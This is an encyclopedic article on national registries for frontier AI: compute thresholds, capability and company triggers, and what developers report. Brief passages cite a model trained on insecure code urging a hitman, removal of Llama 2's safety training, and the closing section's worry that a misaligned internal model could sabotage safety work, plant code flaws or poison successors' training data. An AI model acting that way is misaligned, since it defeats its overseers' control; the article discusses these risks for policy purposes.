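# National registries for reporting government and private AI activity

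## What a national AI registry is and what it is for

A national AI registry is a government-held record of AI models, the companies that develop them, or how organisations use them. The law requires developers, and in some schemes public bodies, to file reports and keep them up to date. Schemes and proposals differ considerably in coverage, but they respond to the same complaint that governments know little about advanced AI beyond what the companies building it choose to tell them.

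In the months after ChatGPT appeared, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that what policymakers knew about the new models depended "entirely" on what companies disclosed. Even the companies could only guess at what their competitors had. Three years later, Hadfield (2026) softened this to "largely" in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. The change seems fair, since China and the European Union had by then introduced some kind of reporting duty.

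### Models, training and deployment

Developers usually report a model, which is a large neural network. The network turns an input, such as a typed question, into numbers, performs a vast number of additions and multiplications on them, and converts the result into text or images. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. A learning algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by trial and error during training, typically by making the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers then tune the network on chosen examples and reward it for good answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

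A FLOP, the unit for measuring a training run, is one floating-point operation, roughly an addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for networks that use all their parameters on every token is six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, use parameters, tokens and FLOP as stand-ins for what a model can do. They would have preferred to test capabilities directly, but judged the tests available in 2024 too weak to decide who must register.

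A company can use a model long before the public sees it. Public deployment means the company offers the model to customers, through an app or an interface for other programs, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Internal deployment means the company uses the model itself, before or without release. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment. Read literally, this rule would let a developer use a powerful model internally for months without registering it.

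### The argument from legibility

Under the 2023 proposal, developers of the largest models would describe them in confidence to a secure office, which in the United States might sit in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Developers would keep the weights and training data. For the time being, the only other rule would be a ban on using unregistered models. The proposal contrasted this approach with the EU AI Act, then in draft, which would have required developers to enter details of their models in a public database and meet substantive requirements.

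Proponents of a registry gave two reasons for it besides officials' lack of information. The first was that executives who answer to shareholders should not be the only people able to see a technology that may reshape the economy. The second was that registration would help officials decide which developers to scrutinize, since companies that mean no harm will mostly comply with a light requirement and those that evade it will look suspicious. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because it works only if officials can discover unregistered developers.

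Hadfield has since made a more general case for the proposal, using the term legibility, which the political scientist James Scott used for the state's ability to see the people and property it governs. Early states could not tax land until they had maps of plots and the names of those responsible for them, and the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames from the 4th century BCE. Royal charters later registered guilds and trading companies. Modern governments register cars, pesticides and securities offerings, and the regulation of each depends on its register.

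On this account, regulators could once keep track of AI well enough through the businesses that used it. If a bank scored loan applicants with a neural network, for example, its existing regulator could oversee that use. Generative models changed this because they are general-purpose. A regulator who watches only particular uses will miss the underlying technology, like an inspector who checks appliances but not the electricity supply. The models are also hard to predict. Hadfield cites an experiment in which a model trained on examples of insecure computer code went on to suggest hiring a hitman to a user unhappy with their spouse.

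Secrecy also makes frontier AI models hard for outsiders to examine. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, and an inventor who wants a patent has to publish how the invention works. Outsiders can question a frontier model, but they cannot afford to rebuild it, and they may not know whether the company has changed it since they tested it.

Hadfield concludes that governments should require registration of AI models they would otherwise not know about, whether or not those models are dangerous. Legislators can therefore support a registry without deciding whether AI threatens human existence, a question governments are badly placed to settle. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe it does, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, finds the idea ridiculous.

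That much is persuasive, but it is less clear that company filings would solve the problem. If nobody understands why these models behave as they do, the developers don't either, and their filings can't give the state that understanding. Hadfield's reply, in effect, is that officials would see across all the developers, which no single company can do, and that a duty to report would push companies to keep better track of what they are building. Scott is also an awkward source of support, because he wrote *Seeing Like a State* largely to warn about officials who trusted their simplified maps over the world the maps described.

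### Four purposes, and some tension between them

McKernon and colleagues wrote the fullest design for a registry. Hadfield is one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it develops the 2023 proposal rather than independently confirming it. The authors give a registry four purposes:

- Monitoring. Officials could follow what frontier models can do and what risks they carry, forecast where capabilities are heading, and share information with other governments in an emergency.
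- Enforcement. When a rule applies to some class of models, the authorities would know which models fall in it and whom to contact. Company registers already do this job in ordinary law, since they record who will accept legal papers on a company's behalf.
- A basis for later rules. Legislators could write requirements for models with particular capabilities, and hold back where the entries show no need.
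- Public expertise. A government that has to read technical filings must hire and train people who understand them.

The paper denies that a registry is a "foot in the door" for heavy regulation, but the uses it lists include licensing, mandatory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Developers therefore have reason to worry. The paper also concedes that companies have reason to avoid reporting, partly because reports may lead to further rules. The third purpose thus works against the first, because the more clearly a registry supports regulation, the more a developer gains by leaving things out.

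They also warn that filings may contain trade secrets, or training techniques that careless imitators could use, and that frequent, detailed reports take up engineers' and officials' time. They propose asking only for information that serves one of the four purposes, and say developers should already have most of it.

### Registration, permission and incident reports

A registry differs from a licence, an incident report and a public transparency report. Under a licensing system, an authority decides whether an activity may go ahead. An incident report describes a single event, such as an injury or a security breach, and is filed after it happens. A developer writes a transparency report about its models for the public, whereas a registry entry goes to the state and may stay confidential.

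The United States uses several of these instruments together to regulate medical devices. Owners of establishments that make devices for the US market must register every year with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and generally list what they make there, as FDA's *Device Registration and Listing* explains. Most paid a fee of $11,423 for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. These steps do not permit them to sell a device that needs authorisation. FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* describes separate procedures in which the maker either shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market or, for most high-risk devices, submits clinical data and obtains approval. Another rule requires a report when a device in use may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

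On its own, the device register only shows the FDA where establishments are and what they produce, which helps officials prepare for public health emergencies. Companies may be tempted to present registration as approval. The FDA's public database, *Establishment Registration & Device Listing*, carries a warning that registration does not denote approval, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) classifies implying otherwise as misbranding. An AI developer could just as easily imply approval by advertising a "government-registered" model.

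A registry can also resemble licensing if the government has the power to suspend entries. Hadfield points out that if buyers must check a model's registration, the government can halt its use by suspending the entry, and she counts this as an advantage. McKernon and colleagues want no licensing in the registry, and they describe a licence as taking effect before release and including a means of removing the product from the market. A registry with a power of suspension has the second of these features. Every developer that files the form is registered, but the government can decide whether it stays registered. Whether this is still "just disclosure" depends on the grounds for suspension, which a statute would have to specify.

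### How far registers check their entries

European chemicals law shows that a very large register can contain many inadequate filings. Under the REACH regulation, companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its identity, uses and safety. When the European Commission (2019) reviewed the system, companies had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers, and about a third of those the agency had checked fell short of the requirements. The agency then had to check only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band. The legal target rose to 20% that year, and the agency said it met the new target, according to a note on JD Supra, a legal commentary site.

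The share of poor dossiers in the whole register may be lower than a third, because the agency may have deliberately picked dossiers that might have gaps before 2019, as it did in 2023. Even so, a great many companies had filed dossiers without meeting the requirements in substance. Dossier checks also can't detect substances that nobody registered, so inspectors have to look for those by checking goods. The European Commission describes 2,603 targeted checks on imports, which covered registration among other duties.

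At the opposite extreme, the US Federal Select Agent Program oversees laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and ricin. A laboratory files a form listing its facilities, the agents it wants to hold, the people who will have access, and the work they will do and where. The programme issues a certificate, which is in effect a licence, only after inspectors have visited to verify the form and confirm that the laboratory meets the safety and security rules. The laboratory typically has to renew the certificate at least every three years.

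The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities at the end of 2024 and carried out 196 inspections that year, a far higher rate than the chemicals agency could manage. This level of checking delays new applicants. Of the 15 new applications the programme reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them in 2019. Feedback after an inspection is quicker. The programme took 19 business days on average to issue its final inspection reports for 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

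The records still contain errors despite close inspection. The programme notified the FBI of 14 security matters in 2024. Nine concerned lost material, and eight of those resulted from poor record-keeping, such as staff using up samples without updating the inventory. Two more concerned agents found outside registered space or missing from the inventory. Laboratories also find these agents by accident, for instance while diagnosing a patient. An unregistered laboratory that does so must notify the programme and then either register, hand over the sample or destroy it. A proposed rule in the Federal Register would add requirements for reporting discoveries.

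A registry of frontier AI would be similar in size to the laboratory programme, since McKernon and colleagues counted only a handful of companies able to build such models in 2024. With so few companies, checking every entry looks affordable. Deciding what an inspector would examine is harder, because a model is a file that can be copied, unlike the freezers and vials in a laboratory.

### The working parts

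Anyone designing a registry has to settle six things. The trigger determines who must report and when the duty begins; in REACH it is the one-tonne threshold. The report is the set of facts to supply. The schedule sets how often registrants must confirm or update those facts, which American device makers do every year. The check is what officials do to verify the entries, and may range from nothing to a site visit. Access determines who may read the entries. The FDA puts its device register online, while Hadfield and colleagues want AI filings kept within government. The sanction is the penalty for filing late, filing falsely or not filing.

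The same six parts apply to private and government registrants. Most of the proposals concern private developers, but governments also build, buy and run AI. The first significant registry that McKernon and colleagues found, which New York City set up in 2019, covered the algorithmic tools of the city's own agencies. Public bodies elsewhere publish AI use case inventories, which list the systems they use or are developing and the purpose of each. These inventories have mostly developed separately from the registries for companies, though registration doesn't require that separation. In the Select Agent Program, for example, federal agencies run 13% of the entities, state and local governments run another 29%, and a government laboratory files the same form as a university.

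## How a frontier development is defined

A registry's trigger has to pick out a small number of AI projects from many thousands, using facts that someone can establish early. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed measuring the computation that goes into a model, its training data, its size, what it can do, and how much money its developer spends or earns. All of these except capability are proxies for either how far a model lies beyond what the government already understands or how much harm it could do. People often treat these as the same aim, but they can require different thresholds.

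### Counting training compute

Most of the laws now in force use training compute. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, because it has to plan for the hardware. The usual rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per token, gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how much each parameter contributed takes about four more.

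Only active parameters count because many large models send each token through a few of their parts and leave the rest idle. A model with two trillion parameters might use 400 billion of them on any one token. If its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just below a line of 10^26. Suppose the developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes, and this adds 10% to the total. The model now stands at 1.056 × 10^26 FLOP and has crossed the line.

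Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on which computation the rule counts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts and the developer adjusts the weights based on the results. If generating attempts used two-thirds of the extra computation and the rule excluded that part, the total would be 9.92 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer would not have to report the model.

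This was a minor worry when post-training took about 1% of the compute budget. By 2025 observers put its share at 10 to 20%, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the fullest argument against compute triggers. The paper raises several other awkward cases. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and a developer might count the repeated stretch either once or twice. A developer might also try a new technique that doesn't improve the model, and it is unclear whether those operations count. If models come to learn continuously from their users, it becomes hard to distinguish running a model from training it.

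Ball and Ramakrishnan complain that each of these questions has many possible answers, that two states with the same threshold in their statutes could choose different answers, and that a developer near the threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps it below.

### The lines in law

| Rule | Line | Does later training count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (Commission guidance) | Yes | In force |
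| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Unclear for fine-tuning | Revoked |
| California | 10^26 operations | Yes | In force |
| New York | 10^26 operations | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

The European Union has given the most detail on what counts toward a model's total training compute. A recital to the AI Act includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as long as they are meant to improve the model before deployment. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the 2023 US executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

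The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model lacks these capabilities, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute as the most concrete of several routes into the category.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. By the formula above, a model with 10 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens would qualify, so this threshold covers models well below the frontier. The model in the worked example would exceed both European thresholds with or without reinforcement learning, but its status in California would depend on that last 10%.

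California and New York impose their duties on developers, based on the models those developers train. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model do not meet the definition. Because starting to train is enough, a developer has to consider the training it intends to do, including reinforcement learning it may not have planned in detail.

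None of these numbers marks a known point of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that models above 10^26 are especially likely to be catastrophic. California's legislature first took up the figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. Most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. The thresholds in proposed international agreements vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One would start regulating at 10^22 FLOP and ban training above 10^24, while two others would start regulating at 10^25 and ban training above 10^27.

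Some of those proposals also set thresholds in FLOP per second, which measures a computer's speed, while a FLOP count measures the total computation used on a model. People easily confuse the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, describe the SB 1047 threshold as operations "per second". A speed threshold applies to a data centre before anyone trains anything in it, but it doesn't measure the computation used on any particular model.

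### Data, size and a line that moves

McKernon and colleagues would not rely on compute alone. In their example, which they chose so as to leave out every model deployed before January 2024, a developer must register a model that meets any one of four conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters when running
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a listed high-risk field or someone has demonstrated that it makes work in such a field easier for newcomers.

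The listed fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons, biological design, cyber-attacks, and the ability of a model to copy or improve itself.

Although data and size both already go into C = 6ND, the separate conditions for them cover models that have unusually large amounts of one relative to the other. A model trained on 10^14 tokens with fewer than about 170 billion active parameters stays below 10^26 FLOP, so only the data condition covers it. Similarly, only the size condition covers a model with 10^12 active parameters trained on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens. Size is the weakest of the three measures because the condition, read literally, would cover a trillion-parameter network that its developer had hardly trained and that could do nothing useful.

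The fourth condition takes its threshold of 10^23 FLOP from the 2023 order, which applied it to biological models. The condition addresses a real problem, since a specialised model can be dangerous at a small fraction of frontier scale. But the EU uses the same threshold for ordinary general-purpose models, and "demonstrated to be capable of lowering the barrier of entry" to cyber-attacks could describe many coding assistants. Read literally, the condition might fill a frontier registry with models far below the frontier. It also covers a model only if someone has already demonstrated that capability.

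Hadfield prefers a threshold that moves. The original proposal (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) set it slightly above GPT-4, then the most advanced model available. Hadfield explains that she and her co-authors expected the threshold to shift, and that they meant it to mark where the government starts to lack information about models, with no claim about where risk begins. No one then has to defend 10^26 as the point where models become dangerous. Officials have less need for another filing about a model of a size they already understand.

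A threshold that rises with each record would exempt smaller models that officials may not understand. If one company registers a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold rises to that figure, a second company can train a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP by a quite different method without having to register it. A band below the record would work better, for example one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the research organisation GovAI, found that a band of this kind would capture a steadier number of models each year than a fixed threshold. However, developers may not know the size of the largest run, and a rival's secret run could change their obligations. The registrar would have to publish the current threshold, and could do so without naming the model behind it.

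### Where compute and capability come apart

A compute threshold works to the extent that models trained with more compute are more capable. That held well enough when a few companies were scaling up similar models by similar methods, and it is still roughly true of models built in the same way at the same time. Several developments have since weakened the connection between compute and capability.

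*The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is too wide to be a precise measurement, but even the low end matters. At a factor of 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. At a factor of 60, the same reduction would take about seven months.

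Developers can get under the compute threshold sooner by reusing existing models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model gains much of the large one's ability without repeating its training. Fine-tuning starts from weights someone else has already trained and typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Counting the compute used in later training doesn't fully solve this. If a rule adds the original developer's compute to the fine-tuner's, anyone who makes a small change to a frontier model becomes a frontier developer, but if it leaves that compute out, almost nobody who fine-tunes will cross the threshold.

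The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act covered models made by distilling a frontier model. The governor and legislature then rewrote the law to resemble California's. DWT's account of the amended definition includes the 10^26 test but not distillation, so the clause seems to have been removed. If so, a company could distil its registered flagship into a smaller model that performs nearly as well, and the smaller model would not be a frontier model in New York. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the flagship, so the removal would matter most when someone else does the distilling.

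A model's capability also depends on computing at the time of use. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and the same weights give better results with more computation at this stage. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU act, the old US order and Britain's non-statutory code, and found that none of them addressed this computation. In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away needs only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons repeatedly. The example does not establish that a hundredfold reduction holds in general.

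OpenAI provided a real example within weeks of the veto of SB 1047. It released o1, a reasoning model, rather than the model far larger than GPT-4 that many people had expected. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, but warn that the figure could be wrong. If the estimate is right, OpenAI would have needed about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, roughly ten times the largest training set that McKernon and colleagues knew of that year.

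Ranking models by compute works even less well for GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. A moving threshold set just above GPT-4.5's training compute would therefore have missed GPT-5, even though it was the more capable model.

A rule could count both training and inference compute by adding their logarithms, with a weight on each, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of a rival's compute but using ten times as much per answer would get the same score. This seems sensible as a research measure, but it has a defect as a legal trigger. Customers partly decide how much compute a model uses per answer, so a developer could have to register because a customer chose a higher setting.

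Still, few critics of compute thresholds want to discard them altogether. Ansari, who surveyed the literature, considers them useful as a pre-screen, an easy way to find models that deserve a closer look. A crude proxy does less harm in a registry than in a licensing system, because a developer included by mistake loses some staff time filling in a form but can keep selling its product. Missing a model is a worse error, because nobody at the registry will look closely at a model that the pre-screen didn't flag.

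### Triggers based on capability

Officials can define a frontier model by testing what it can do. The US government adopted this approach in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decides which models meet the threshold. A law-firm note on the legal news site Mondaq attributes the order to the arrival of models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

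The order creates no registry. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, none of this may be read as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance. According to Mondaq's note, participation will probably be close to compulsory in practice because staying out would hurt a developer's reputation. The order's definition differs significantly from the compute thresholds because it depends on how good a model is at hacking, regardless of its size or cost.

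Only a small circle of people knows what the White House's AI framework counts as a frontier development. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. It was still confidential in September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Companies don't have to disclose whether they took part. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products. If that is accurate, officials are applying an unwritten test of size or prestige before they test any capability.

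There are decent reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Foreign intelligence services could learn from them which attacks the United States can detect, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. But secrecy is a problem when people are supposed to follow the rule. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that smaller companies and outside researchers cannot know what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

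In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests that officials could use a public screen based on computing or capability, followed by secret tests. American export controls have long combined published technical limits, such as the bit length of encryption or the performance of a processor, with classified assessment methods, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without knowing how the government made its assessments.

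Even with published tests, a capability trigger tends to take effect late, because nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and they are hardest to determine during training. The federal order ties its access period to a planned release, although companies use new models internally before then. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of anything the public could use.

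Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based on dangerous properties rewards developers for not looking for them. A company that never tests whether its model can help make a pathogen never gets the result that would require it to register. The federal process partly avoids this serious flaw because the government does the testing, but the government tests only what developers bring to it.

### Regulating the developer

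Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to define frontier companies rather than frontier models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on the relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

Their argument rests partly on an analogy with finance. Drug regulators approve individual products, which suits an industry where a product takes years to develop and then stays the same. Banks change their products constantly, and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Financial regulators therefore impose many duties on the institution, according to its size. Like banks, frontier AI developers keep changing products that are already in use.

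A company-level trigger also covers risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might protect an important algorithm poorly and lose it to a foreign government. It might run hundreds of small models together, all well below the compute threshold, on a task that would otherwise need one large model. Or it might connect a highly capable model that has no dangerous knowledge of biology to a weaker model that has a lot. A form about a single model would miss these risks, but a company that had to report regularly on all its work could be asked about them. The company also would not need to decide whether an updated model was legally a new one.

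The approach has weaknesses, and its two proponents admit the main ones. A company could, for example, split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this trick for decades in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that it would be easy to spot with so few firms involved. The argument is convincing for well-known American companies, but less so for a foreign developer whose accounts the registrar can't obtain.

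Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about dangerous models from companies that spend little. Once algorithms improve enough, a small firm may be able to distil or fine-tune a model that helps people make weapons, and a billion-dollar spending threshold would not cover it. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Their definition of the relevant research is also loose. It covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning comparable to typical human cognition, and a company's lawyers could argue at length about which salaries and failed experiments count.

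California and New York combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, is a large frontier developer with heavier duties. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding those duties by training through a subsidiary. But revenue is an odd measure of who is at the frontier, because a start-up with billions from investors and no product yet would escape the heavier duties while training a model as large as anyone's. A spending threshold would cover it. Legislators may have chosen revenue because it tracks a company's ability to pay for compliance, which is a fair reason to vary the duties but a poor one for deciding which companies the state needs to know about.

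Because the hybrid applies the model test first, it also has the problems of a compute threshold. A rich company that kept every model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not count as a frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat hybrids of this kind as a sensible intermediate step. A rule that required a developer to report if it exceeded either the compute threshold or the spending threshold would close more gaps. The compute test would cover a low-spending newcomer with a very large model, and the spending test would cover an established company whose best work no longer showed up in its training totals. Neither would cover a small firm with a cheap, dangerous, specialised model, which only something like McKernon and colleagues' fourth condition would include.

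### Revising the line

Everyone who has proposed a numerical threshold expects to change it. They disagree about which way it should go.

A compute threshold meant to catch dangerous models has to fall as algorithms improve, because each year a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* reaches this conclusion and adds that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A threshold meant to track the frontier has to rise instead, because compute gets cheaper and ordinary models cross it. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. McKernon and colleagues chose 10^26 in 2024 because no existing model had reached it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 models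 above 10^25 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. The number of models crossing each threshold also grows from year to year.

If a legislature keeps its compute threshold fixed, its registry will cover a growing number of models but miss the dangerous ones that need the least compute. It can avoid both problems only by setting separate thresholds for separate purposes, as the EU does with its two.

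The EU's compute thresholds are also the easiest to change. The Commission can revise them and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) approves of the speed but notes that the power comes with no method for choosing the new figure.

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year and recommend changes. Any change requires legislation, so a poorly chosen threshold could last for at least another session. New York's Department of Financial Services may make rules to implement the law, a broad power that California's agency lacks. An agency can't ordinarily use such a power to replace a threshold written into the statute, but it could decide what counts towards the threshold, including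 how to treat failed runs and generated data. From 2028, the New York department can also recommend amendments in its annual report.

Legislators can reduce the need to revise a threshold by setting it in dollars. A late amendment to SB 1047 required a covered model to have cost at least $100 million in compute as well as exceeding 10^26 operations. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the effective compute threshold rises without a vote. This keeps ordinary models out of a frontier registry, but it doesn't capture models that become dangerous at lower cost, so someone still has to decide each year how far below the threshold to look.

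## What a developer reports and when

A developer that crosses the threshold has to fill in a form. McKernon and colleagues propose one with eleven groups of questions. Hadfield sketches a shorter version covering three measures of size (compute, data and parameters), the nature and sources of the training data, the tests the developer ran, and whatever it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The last item covers more than test results, because engineers often notice things about a model that no formal test records.

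### The form, field by field

On the form, the developer first gives its legal name, its registration or tax number, an address and an emergency contact whom officials could call after an incident. It also gives the model family's trade name, a unique name for each version, the release date, and whether the version is still on the market. Providing this takes the developer almost no effort, since company registers already hold most of it. An optional list adds revenue per model, major clients and foreign ownership, which companies would be more reluctant to disclose.

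The questions on openness cover the licence and whether users can get the weights, training data and source code. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can cut off access until it has a fix, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. BadLlama showed that the safety training in Meta's openly released Llama 2 could easily be removed. A regulator would want to know about a release of open weights beforehand. The developer loses little by answering, because the release will soon make the answer public.

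The developer reports total parameters and training compute, each to within 10%, and training data in tokens, to within 5%. It also reports the average number of active parameters, for which the proposal sets no tolerance. Officials could use these figures to forecast capabilities and to decide which models to look at more closely. They could also check the figures against each other with C = 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is active parameters and D is training tokens. If a developer reports 500 billion active parameters, 50 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would need to explain the discrepancy, because the first two figures imply 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

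The tolerances create a problem near the threshold. A developer could report 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that used 1.05 × 10^26, which is within the permitted error but below the proposal's threshold of 10^26. A statute would have to specify whether the tolerance applies when deciding if a model must be reported, as well as to the reported figure. The figures also have commercial value. A rival that knew a model's size, data and compute would know how the developer balanced them, and companies spend a lot of money working out that balance.

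The developer describes its data by ticking categories on a list, such as text, labelled images of people, voice recordings, genetic sequences, or the toxicity of chemicals. If it ticks genetic sequences, officials would know to check whether the lower threshold for high-risk fields applies. McKernon and colleagues' executive summary also lists the provenance of the data, but their detailed recommendation leaves out sources and copyright status for now. They expect developers to resist disclosing these details because datasets are a competitive advantage and naming the sources could bring lawsuits. Hadfield's list includes sources. That makes it the better choice if the purpose is to understand what a model may have learned, though it would probably make the registry harder to pass into law.

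Architecture is the hardest field to fill in and to interpret. The developer describes the general type of network, the number and kinds of layers, any external memory, the kinds of input and output, and significant departures from standard designs. The description should have enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not enough to rebuild it. Officials need some of this information to interpret the other reported figures, since an efficient design can outperform a larger model. But competitors would most like to know about the departures from standard designs, and officials will struggle to tell a vague description from a complete one, so developers will probably write vague descriptions.

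McKernon and colleagues are most cautious about hardware. They would ask for the total speed of the clusters that train and run the model, and whether the model runs on the developer's own machines or a named cloud provider's. They also recommend asking for the number and types of chips, but less strongly. They would not ask where the data centres are, because a leaked list would help saboteurs and spies. Governments do lose files, as when attackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office in 2015. Without the locations, however, officials can't visit the clusters.

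Developers would also describe how they protect the weights, the source code, their private training data and any personal information. With a common scale, such as the RAND research institute's security levels for model weights, a regulator could see which company would be easiest for a foreign intelligence service to steal from. An intelligence service that obtained the filings could learn the same thing.

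The form does not require developers to run any particular evaluation. They report the tests they have already run, including the methods, scores, results on individual test items where possible, attempts to break the safeguards, and the risks they found. This gives officials their best view of what a model can do. But like a capability trigger, it also gives companies an incentive not to test their models. McKernon and colleagues want to require evaluations once good ones exist, which would remove most of that incentive.

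The last two fields take little work to fill in. For functions, the developer writes a few plain sentences about what the model does and any major alternative uses it has discovered, and links to the model's public documentation. For monitoring after release, the developer lists the safety indicators it watches, the level at which each one triggers a response, what that response is, and when it would tell the authorities. After an accident, a regulator could compare the company's conduct with this plan, so lawyers may advise the company to promise as little as possible.

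### What a release-based form misses

McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration before public release, but rejected it for practical reasons. A developer can't report final compute or test results halfway through training, and companies build many models that they never release. They admit that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or the developer loses control of it during testing. They also note that drugs are registered before clinical trials, pesticides before manufacture and nuclear facilities at the design stage. They think governments should eventually see AI models during development too.

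Until then, the registry would hold nothing about abandoned training runs, or about research that changes what the next model can do. The biggest gap is internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos was in wide use inside the company during the later stages of the model's development. They worry that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could distort safety work, write exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors.

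One definition of an internally deployed model covers any model that does privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure. Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. Under those, a developer would stop reporting a model on the day of its release, even if the model kept writing the code used to train the next one.

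Their proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

- Capabilities: how the internal model relates to public ones and where it exceeds them, how it scores on tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it.
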